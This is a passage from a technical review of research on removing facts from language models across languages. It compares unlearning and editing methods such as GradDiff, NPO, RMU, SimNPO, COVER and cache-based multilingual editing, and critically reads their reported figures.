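Xiang and colleagues describe the change for question $i$ at layer $l$ as a common shift plus a part specific to the question:

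$$\Delta_i^{(l)} = g^{(l)} + \varepsilon_i^{(l)}$$

In most languages, the common shift was about equally large at every layer, and the part specific to each question grew towards the output. In Chinese, the common shift also increased sharply between about layers 8 and 18. Unlearning evidently changes the whole network a little, so "mainly late" is a better description of the changes that differ between questions than of the total change.

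The model's states after unlearning also did not return to what they were before it learned about any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is still there. But the unlearned model still knows the other 198 authors and has learned to refuse questions, so its states should differ from the original's even if it had lost all knowledge of the two authors. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had learned only about the other 198.

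### Whether strong languages spread forgetting further

Xiang and colleagues report that forgetting spreads more from languages with more training text, which they identify as English and Chinese. Their results support this for English but not for Chinese. Averaged over the models taught in the other four languages, unlearning in English lowered Qwen's scores by about 27 points, compared with 14 for German, 9 for Russian, 8 for Chinese and 5 for Turkish. English also had the largest effect in Gemma, at 66 points, and when the team used gradient ascent or NPO.

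These averages compare models that learned the facts in different languages. A fairer test of direction starts with the languages equal, as in the version of Qwen that learned about the authors in all five. In that model, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 49 points, and unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by 32. For English and German, the corresponding drops were 45 and 39 points. Each figure has a margin of 10 to 14 points, so neither difference is clear. In the Gemma version, the difference between English and Turkish was large (76 points against 14), but that was again a single run.

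Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, used a similar design with more languages. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B about TOFU's fictitious authors in ten languages, then unlearned two of those authors in one language. They say the effects mostly stayed within that language and, when they did spread, often went from weaker languages to stronger ones. With GradDiff-KL, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the Russian answers to 38% of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced that of the English answers to 20%.

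The result in that example depends heavily on the method. The corresponding figures are 50% and 46% with plain GradDiff, and 84% and 85% with NPO. The next table averages the paper's probabilities for the answers to the unwanted questions over the nine languages not used for unlearning. Before unlearning, the probability was between 0.90 and 0.98. In a model that never learned about the two authors, it was between 0.08 and 0.13, except in Hindi (0.31).

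| Unlearned in | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Indonesian | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Arabic | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

With GradDiff and NPO, unlearning in English spread forgetting to other languages at least as far as unlearning in any other language did. Unlearning in Indonesian or Russian spread it further only with GradDiff-KL, and some of that effect was broader damage to the model. With this method, the probability of Indonesian answers about untargeted authors fell from 0.96 to 0.55 after unlearning in Indonesian, while the equivalent English probability fell from 0.98 to 0.76 after unlearning in English.

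Individual answers can also mislead. Farashah and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with a case in which applying GradDiff in French disrupted the English answer about Al-Kuwaiti's prize, while applying it in English left the French answer intact. On average, however, GradDiff spread forgetting slightly further from English to French, where the probability fell to 25% of its earlier value, than from French to English, where it fell to 33%.

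The claim that forgetting stays mostly local fits NPO much better than GradDiff, which lowered the probability of the French answers from 0.96 to 0.24 when applied in English. The measure may also understate forgetting, because it is a geometric mean over all the tokens in an answer. If 19 tokens of a 20-token answer keep a probability of 0.95 but the one that names the city falls to one in a million, the answer still scores about 0.48, even though the model would almost never name the right city. Xiang's score depends on whether the reply is right, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

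### Resources, grammar and script

*Learn and Unlearn* (2024), an earlier account, focused on how much training text each language has. It reports that unlearning fake information in English worked well for questions in high-resource languages, which have a lot of training text, but that questions in low-resource languages needed unlearning in the language of the fake information. Models replied in that language 19% of the time when asked in a low-resource language, compared with 3% for high-resource languages. This suggests that questions in low-resource languages led the models back to what they had learned in the language of the fake information.

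Farashah and colleagues argue that resources alone cannot explain how far unlearning spreads between languages, and their results support this. They put Japanese and Arabic in the same top class for resources as English and French, but unlearning in Japanese or Arabic spread much less. With GradDiff, unlearning in Indonesian, which is two classes lower, spread almost as widely as unlearning in English. Similarity in grammar predicted transfer better than similarity in sounds, but its correlation with transfer was only 0.35 to 0.40, so it explained at most 16% of the variation.

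Script is a more promising explanation, since English, French and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet. But Korean uses a different script, and GradDiff in Korean still reduced the probability of the English answers to 0.29, further than unlearning in French did.

Lizzo and Heck tested script more directly by writing the same Hindi and Chinese sentences in both their own script and Latin letters. To make models forget 20 authors, they used a different method, which subtracts directions linked to the unwanted facts from the weights. A model passed if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference from a model that had never learned about those authors.

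After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi written in its own script (0.040). After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but clearly failed in English (0.002). When the Hindi training text was in Latin letters, it narrowly passed in English (0.112). The language was the same, so the script must account for the difference. Aya-23 showed the same pattern.

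A p-value only indicates whether the test detected a difference, so 0.174 does not mean four times as much forgetting as 0.040. Unlearning in Hindi reduced Llama 3's general ability in English by 31% but left detectable knowledge of the authors, so the failure in English did not happen because the unlearning was too weak.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, attribute the broader reach of English to its large share of the training text, but their results for languages in the same script are nearly the same in both directions. In Llama 3, English to Spanish scored 0.197 and Spanish to English 0.182. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese removed nearly all access to the unwanted facts in every language tested, while gradient ascent in Arabic left an average of 0.221 in the other languages.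 Gradient ascent also left little access to the facts the model was meant to keep, so the broad reach of English and Japanese there may come mostly from damage to the model.

All these studies find that unlearning a fact in one language does not guarantee forgetting in another, and that the effect of unlearning in language A on language B does not predict the effect of B on A. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends the first finding to 174 languages, where fewer than 20% of the other ways of reaching a fact were blocked as fully as the language of unlearning. The studies disagree about whether forgetting spreads further from stronger languages. It usually does from English, but the results for Chinese, Japanese and Arabic show that plenty of training text is not enough, and the apparent advantage of weaker languages comes largely from one method.

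### Shared and separate parts in the weights

Lizzo and Heck also tried to separate what the languages share from what belongs to each one. They trained small additional matrices on the facts in each language, then split these matrices into a common part and a remainder for each language. Removing the common part from the model's weights made the model forget in all the languages, while removing one language's remainder mostly affected that language.

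This is consistent with a shared core with some separate parts for each language, and it tests the weights directly, which studying hidden states cannot do. But the matrices show which changes would produce the facts, and the model may store them elsewhere. Lizzo and Heck also report that removing the common part harmed the model in all the languages, so some of the forgetting may come from losing abilities the model needs for every answer.

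### What invented facts leave out

Using invented authors lets researchers know exactly what a model learned, but models learn real facts differently, in ways that matter for removal. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from a huge number of documents in many languages, and can form a separate copy of the fact in each language. The models in these studies learned about Al-Kuwaiti after pretraining, from 20 questions and answers that they saw a few times. Xiang's models often learned these facts in only one language, so they could not have learned a separate copy in each.

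Gemma's results suggest that the loss in other languages depends on which languages the model learned the facts in. After unlearning in English, Gemma lost 42 points in Chinese when it had learned the facts only in Chinese, but 11 points when it had learned them in all five languages. The Russian loss shrank from 60 points to 39. In Qwen, though, the losses in German and Turkish were about the same either way, and those in Russian and Chinese were slightly larger when the model had learned the facts in every language.

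Xiang and colleagues say their results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining, and cite work suggesting that such knowledge responds differently to unlearning. Lizzo and Heck express a similar reservation about real personal data. If fine-tuning stores facts less deeply than pretraining does, late suppression may be easier to produce in these experiments than it would be for a well-known fact.

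One of Farashah's experiments did use content from pretraining: stereotypes about nationalities. The team trained Aya in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a stereotype, and it then gave substantially fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The transfer was broader than for the authors, but a preference for "Unknown" can spread without any loss of knowledge. The team had to add a penalty to stop the model from also giving neutral answers to unrelated questions.

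## What it takes to remove a fact in many languages

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much models retain of a fact in other languages after unlearning it in one, across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught copies of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) facts about invented authors in one of 27 languages, unlearned some of the facts in that language, then tested the models in all the others.

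Their score compares three models. Let $p_{\text{U}}$ be the probability that the unlearned model assigns to the right answer, $p_{\text{FT}}$ the probability before unlearning, and $p_{\text{O}}$ the probability in a model that never learned the unwanted facts. Then

$$\text{removal} = \frac{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{U}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}}$$

A score of 100% means that the right answer is no more likely than in the model that never learned the fact. The shortfall from 100% measures the access that remains. To compare methods fairly, the team stopped each run once its score reached at least 95% in the language used for unlearning.

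The table shows the averages for three methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Removal in the language of unlearning | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
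| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model kept over a third of its access to the fact in languages other than the one used for unlearning, and three-quarters in the worst of them. The worst language was often a major one, such as Russian (27 of 70 models) or English (10). A developer who tested only the language of unlearning would wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

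These are shares of the gain from fine-tuning, which was much smaller outside the language used for training. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. A third of 0.09 is only 0.03, although the gain was far larger than 0.09 in some languages.

GradDiff's average removal score of 110.5% is the highest, but it is also a warning sign. A score above 100% means that the right answer became less likely than in a model never trained on facts about the author, so unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to answer in those languages. The score also exaggerates small drops where the model had learned little. If training raised an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 and unlearning lowered it to 0.09, the score would be 120%. Despite the high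 average, GradDiff scored below 90% in 29% of the languages.

### RMU as a localized removal

RMU is the closest of the three methods to a localized removal. It picks one layer $l$ and trains the model to push its hidden states on unwanted text $x_f$ towards a fixed random direction $u$, while keeping its states on other text $x_r$ close to those of the original model:

$$J_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{(l)}(x_r) - h^{(l)}_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

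Later layers then receive a meaningless state and cannot extract the answer from it. In this standard form, neither term depends on the layers after layer $l$, so the terms produce no gradient for those layers' weights. Skow and colleagues used the eighth layer but do not specify which weights up to that layer the training could change.

The eighth of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers is fairly early. Harrasse and colleagues found that early layers are mostly language-specific, so scrambling the states there for a German question may leave the states for the Russian version usable. SimNPO and GradDiff calculate their losses from the model's output and can change every layer, which may be why they worked better across languages. A later target layer might help RMU, but this is a guess because the team used the same layer throughout.

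### The same question in another script

One experiment with Hindi changed only the script of the question, keeping the language and the answer the same. Researchers made a model unlearn facts using questions in Latin letters and answers in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. For a question about which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

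Other facts showed the same effect. Over 16 runs, unlearning lowered the log-probability of the answer more when the test questions were in the script used for unlearning. The extra drop was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. Because the answer was the same in both cases, the unlearning must have acted largely on how the model gets from the question to the fact.

This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where changing only the language of the question left less than 10% of the access. Part of the difference may be because the Hindi runs all stopped after 100 updates, regardless of how much the model had forgotten.

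Lizzo and Heck found better transfer between the two scripts. When they unlearned facts in Hindi written in Latin letters, both Llama 3 and Aya-23 also passed the test in Devanagari (0.153 and 0.178, where anything above 0.1 is a pass). In the other direction, Aya-23 passed and Llama 3 narrowly failed (0.090). Lizzo and Heck changed the script of the answers as well as the questions, and they subtracted directions from the weights instead of training the model further, so either difference could explain the better transfer.

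Even within English, the effect of unlearning depends on how a question is worded. After unlearning, the right answer to one question had a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is". If rewording a question in English can still bring out a fact, the fact is unlikely to have disappeared in every other language.

### Facts learned in several languages

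In the main experiment, each model had learned the facts in only one language, whereas a well-known fact appears in a model's training data in many. To get closer to this, Skow's team taught models the same facts in six languages at once, then applied SimNPO in one, two or three of them.

The experiments used three sets of six languages with each of the three models, giving nine cases. For the models taught in six languages, the table averages over every possible choice of unlearning languages, and the range covers the nine cases.

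| Languages in which the model learned the facts | Languages of unlearning | Access left in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same one | 18% |
| Six | One | 72–88% |
| Six | Two | 40–73% |
| Six | Three | 17–52% |

Unlearning in one language therefore removed most of what had transferred to other languages, but little of what the model had learned in those languages directly. We would expect this if the model forms a separate copy of a fact for each language in which it learns that fact. The comparison is rough because the first row covers different languages from the others, and the models had less knowledge to lose in that row. But the gap is large, and suggests that tests on facts learned in one language make removal look much easier than it would be for a fact learned in many, such as the capital of France.

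The number of languages mattered more than which ones the developer chose. In all nine cases, an average set of three languages left less access to the fact than the best set of two.

### Choosing which languages to train in

A developer who cannot collect or translate the unwanted facts in every language has to choose a few languages for unlearning. English was the best single language in eight of the nine cases, but the best single languages do not necessarily make the best group. Among English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, Japanese was the worst single choice for all three models. Yet in the first run with Tiny Aya and Qwen, the best group of three was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst was English, Spanish and Chinese. A likely reason is that unlearning in other languages has little effect on facts in Japanese, so the developer has to train in Japanese directly,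 whereas it removes facts more easily in English.

The team's method, COVER, tries to find good groups without running any unlearning for the new request. It starts with harmless questions in every language and records the model's hidden state at the end of each, averaging the similarities over all layers. For a source language $s$ and a target language $t$, it calculates a margin

$$M_{s\to t} = \text{average of}\;\big[\mathrm{sim}(\text{question}, \text{its translation}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{question}, \text{closest other question})\big]$$

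The margin is high if the model clearly matches a question in $s$ with its translation in $t$ rather than another question in $t$. The margin is a stricter version of the test behind the semantic hub, which used only one unrelated sentence for comparison.

A group of source languages covers a target as well as its best member. If Swahili has a margin of 0.1 from English and 0.3 from Arabic, the pair covers Swahili with 0.3. The simplest rule is to choose the group with the highest average coverage of the languages outside it. COVER adds a small linear model, fitted to the results of earlier unlearning runs, that also accounts for how uneven the coverage is and whether more than one source supports each target.

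The team tested the removal of two new sets of facts, A and B, training on groups of three languages from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. The next table shows how much access to the facts remained in the languages left out of training.

| Model and set of facts | Average group of three | Group chosen by COVER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39% | 29% | 27% |
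| Tiny Aya, B | 37% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen, A | 50% | 43% | 13% |
| Qwen, B | 47% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama, A | 49% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama, B | 50% | 42% | 15% |

COVER beat an average choice of languages every time, but between a quarter and nearly half of the access to the facts remained. The smallest gain, 3.8 points for Llama, had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across five orderings of the training data, so a developer could not rely on it. For Tiny Aya and Qwen, the simple rule chose the same languages, so the fitted model added nothing. For Llama on set A, reusing the group that had worked best for an earlier set of facts reduced the remaining access by about three times as much as COVER did.

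On human-translated news articles, the gains were smaller still. COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the prompt was the start of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it came from the middle. Still, making the choice takes little compute, since it only requires running the model on harmless text. The results also show that similar hidden states are somewhat useful for predicting where unlearning will spread, although the similarity cannot prove that two languages use the same stored copy.

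### The cost of training in every language

The direct solution is to unlearn the fact in every language the model learned it in. Skow's team did this for all six languages in each of the nine cases and had another language model grade the written answers.

| Languages of unlearning | Answers that give the unwanted fact in full | Unreadable answers about unwanted facts | Drop in the probability of answers to keep |
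|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best group of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Training in all six languages removed the most, but about one answer in seven still disclosed everything. It also made unreadable answers more than five times as common as they were after training in English alone.

The paper argues that training in every language increases the damage to unrelated abilities, but these figures only partly support that. The probability of the answers the model was meant to keep fell by almost the same amount with six languages as with English alone. It fell less with the best group of three, but the team chose that group after seeing the results, with this damage as one of the criteria. The unreadable answers were replies to questions about the unwanted facts, so they don't show that the model writes nonsense about anything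 else. Still, a model that answers such questions with nonsense is less useful than one that admits it doesn't know.

Six languages are also few compared with the 174 in the benchmark, and the figures don't show what would happen with dozens. The developer would need translations of the unwanted facts into every language used, which may be unacceptable if the facts are private or dangerous.

Some of the damage depends on how much weight each language gets in training. In another experiment, the team gave more weight to source languages whose gradients resembled those of the languages left out. In Llama, with English, Arabic and Japanese as sources, this lowered the share of answers that gave the unwanted fact in full from 31.8% to 26.3%, but the share of unreadable answers rose from 5.7% to 18.5%. In Qwen, with Chinese in place of Japanese, full disclosure fell from 34.4% to 25.7% without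 any such rise in unreadable answers.

### Removing what the languages share in the weights

A developer could remove the part of the weights that all the languages use for the fact, instead of training on more languages. Lizzo and Heck did this by finding the overlap between the directions in the weights that encode the unwanted facts in each language. Their method first discards what those directions share with directions for unrelated tasks, to protect the model's other abilities.

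What is left for one language is the part of its directions at right angles to the overlap. If $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the overlap, and $b$ is a direction found for Hindi, the Hindi remainder is

$$b_{\text{Hindi}} = b - \sum_{j}(b\cdot c_j)\,c_j$$

In Aya-23, the overlap between languages was substantial. Removing the shared part makes a model forget in every language, but it is unclear whether this also damages the model's general ability. According to the abstract of *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, the removal harms all the languages, but according to the results section, the models kept strong general ability. In the abstract, "harm" may just mean forgetting. The paper presents this experiment only as a chart, without the underlying numbers, so the result needs to be replicated before a developer relies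 on it.

Lizzo and Heck also tested unlearning in all languages but one, then checked the language left out. For Llama 4, unlearning in English alone failed the test in Hindi (0.085), but joint unlearning in the languages other than Hindi passed it (0.123). For Magistral, joint unlearning without Chinese scored 0.141 in Chinese, compared with 0.021 for unlearning in English alone.

They report an improvement for every language they left out, but their figures contain at least one exception. In Aya-23, joint unlearning scored 0.165 in Spanish, lower than unlearning in English alone (0.248). The languages left out may also have been partly present in the training. Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters counted as separate languages, so the joint training that left out Hindi in Devanagari probably included the same sentences in Latin letters.

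Joint unlearning reduced general ability modestly in most languages and greatly in Chinese. Llama 4's fell by 3% in English and 13% in Hindi, while Magistral's fell by 49% in Chinese. Unlearning directly in Chinese caused almost as large a drop (44%), so the damage seems to come more from how this method affects Chinese than from the number of languages.

### One change for several languages

In *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to change a fact in several languages through neurons that the languages share. For each fact, they ran about 30 rewordings in each language through the model and kept the neurons that were among the most often active in every language. They then searched for a single change to those neurons' activations, at the last token of the subject, that would make the model give the new answer in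 every language.

Unlike a ROME edit in English, the same change has to produce "Rome" after an English question and "罗马" (Rome) after a Chinese one.

After the team edited Llama-3.1-8B in both languages, the model gave exactly the new answer to 93.4% of reworded English questions and 81.2% of reworded Chinese ones. The competing method with the best average, a multilingual version of PMET, reached 69.1% and 67.0%. With the competing methods, edits in one language also interfered with edits in the other. MEMIT's average score in English fell from 68.2 to 58.6 when the team also edited the Chinese version of each fact. Hu and colleagues saw little interference in a similar test, so it seems to depend on the model or on how the edits are combined.

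Restricting the change to shared neurons contributed very little to this success. When Zhang and colleagues changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, the average score fell only from 74.9 to 74.7. Changing every neuron in those layers also scored 74.9. At the best setting, 68% of the neurons in each layer counted as shared, so the selection excluded only 32%. Most of the benefit must come from searching for one change that works in all the languages.

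The choice of layer mattered more. An edit in layer 12 alone scored 73.4, while an edit in the last layer alone scored 33.4. Each score includes 25 automatic points because the method never affects questions about other subjects, so the edit in the last layer almost completely failed. This fits the evidence that a model can use one representation for several languages until it generates the words of the answer.

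However, the method has a basic flaw as a way of removing facts, because it suppresses them without erasing them, even if it works in 12 languages. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each change in an external cache, together with the subject's name in every edited language. The program applies the change only if a question contains exactly one of those names. If a user misspells the name, or asks in a language the cache doesn't cover, the model answers from its original weights. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the cache.

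### Training a model to carry edits across languages

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, trained a model to apply an edit written in one language to questions in another. Their training examples pair an edit in English, such as a change of governing party, with a question in Chinese. The model has to answer in Chinese with the new information if the question concerns the edited fact, and answer as before if it doesn't. A second stage rewards answers in the language of the question, because the model sometimes responded in the language of the edit.

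Wang, Liang and colleagues had observed that models could answer Chinese questions using a new fact stated in English in the prompt, and the training builds on this ability.

The table gives Llama 2's results after edits in English, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. LTE is an earlier method that trains the model to use edits, but without cross-language examples.

| Method | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese | Average over 12 languages |
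|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 50 | 56 |
| LTE | 100 | 77 | 79 |
| Edit training across languages | 100 | 95 | 90 |

When the team left out the training examples that crossed languages, the Chinese score fell back to 77, so those examples account for nearly all of the improvement. The second stage added only 1.5 to 3 points to the overall average. Training lowered English scores on two tests of common sense by nearly 5 points each, but results on Chinese tests mostly improved.

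Removal is difficult for the same reason as with the cache. The training changes the weights once, but the system stores each later edit in an external memory and adds it to the prompt when a question seems relevant. The original fact stays in the weights. To remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the developer would have to store an instruction not to mention it, which would fail whenever the system did not retrieve it. The team tested only replacements, so it is unclear whether the model would follow an instruction to withhold an answer as reliably as it adopts a new one.

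Both methods are useful when a developer controls every question and answer and needs to update the model, for example after a change of government. They are not enough for a developer who releases the weights and wants a private address removed from them.

### When only one language should forget

Sometimes the aim is to remove content in only one language. A publisher might own the rights to the Spanish translation of a novel but not to the original, and ask a developer to remove only the Spanish text. Unlearning then succeeds if the model loses the text in Spanish and keeps it in other languages. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* introduced a benchmark, CLLPU, to test whether unlearning stays within the intended language. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese removed nearly all access to the content in every language tested.

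The methods in Skow's benchmark also fit this aim poorly when the model had learned the facts in one language. RMU removed 63.5% of the access in other languages and SimNPO removed 81.8%. Both figures are far too high for a developer who wants to limit the removal to a single language, though still too low for one who wants the fact gone everywhere. When the model had learned the facts in six languages, unlearning in one left most of the access in the other five, which is much closer to what the publisher would want. How well a removal stays within one language therefore depends on both the method and how the model learned the facts.

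Lizzo and Heck made the most direct attempt to confine forgetting to one language, by removing that language's remainder. They report that the model showed little or no forgetting in the other languages and kept nearly all of its general ability in them, while losing a little in the chosen language. They give no exact figures for this or for removing the shared part.

The developer also has to decide whether "in Spanish" refers to the question, the answer or both. An English-speaking user could ask in English for the Spanish text. In Skow's results, RMU removed 91.1% of the access when the question changed language but the answer stayed in the language of unlearning. Unlearning in Spanish would therefore probably block most such requests. The user could still ask for the original and have another program translate it.
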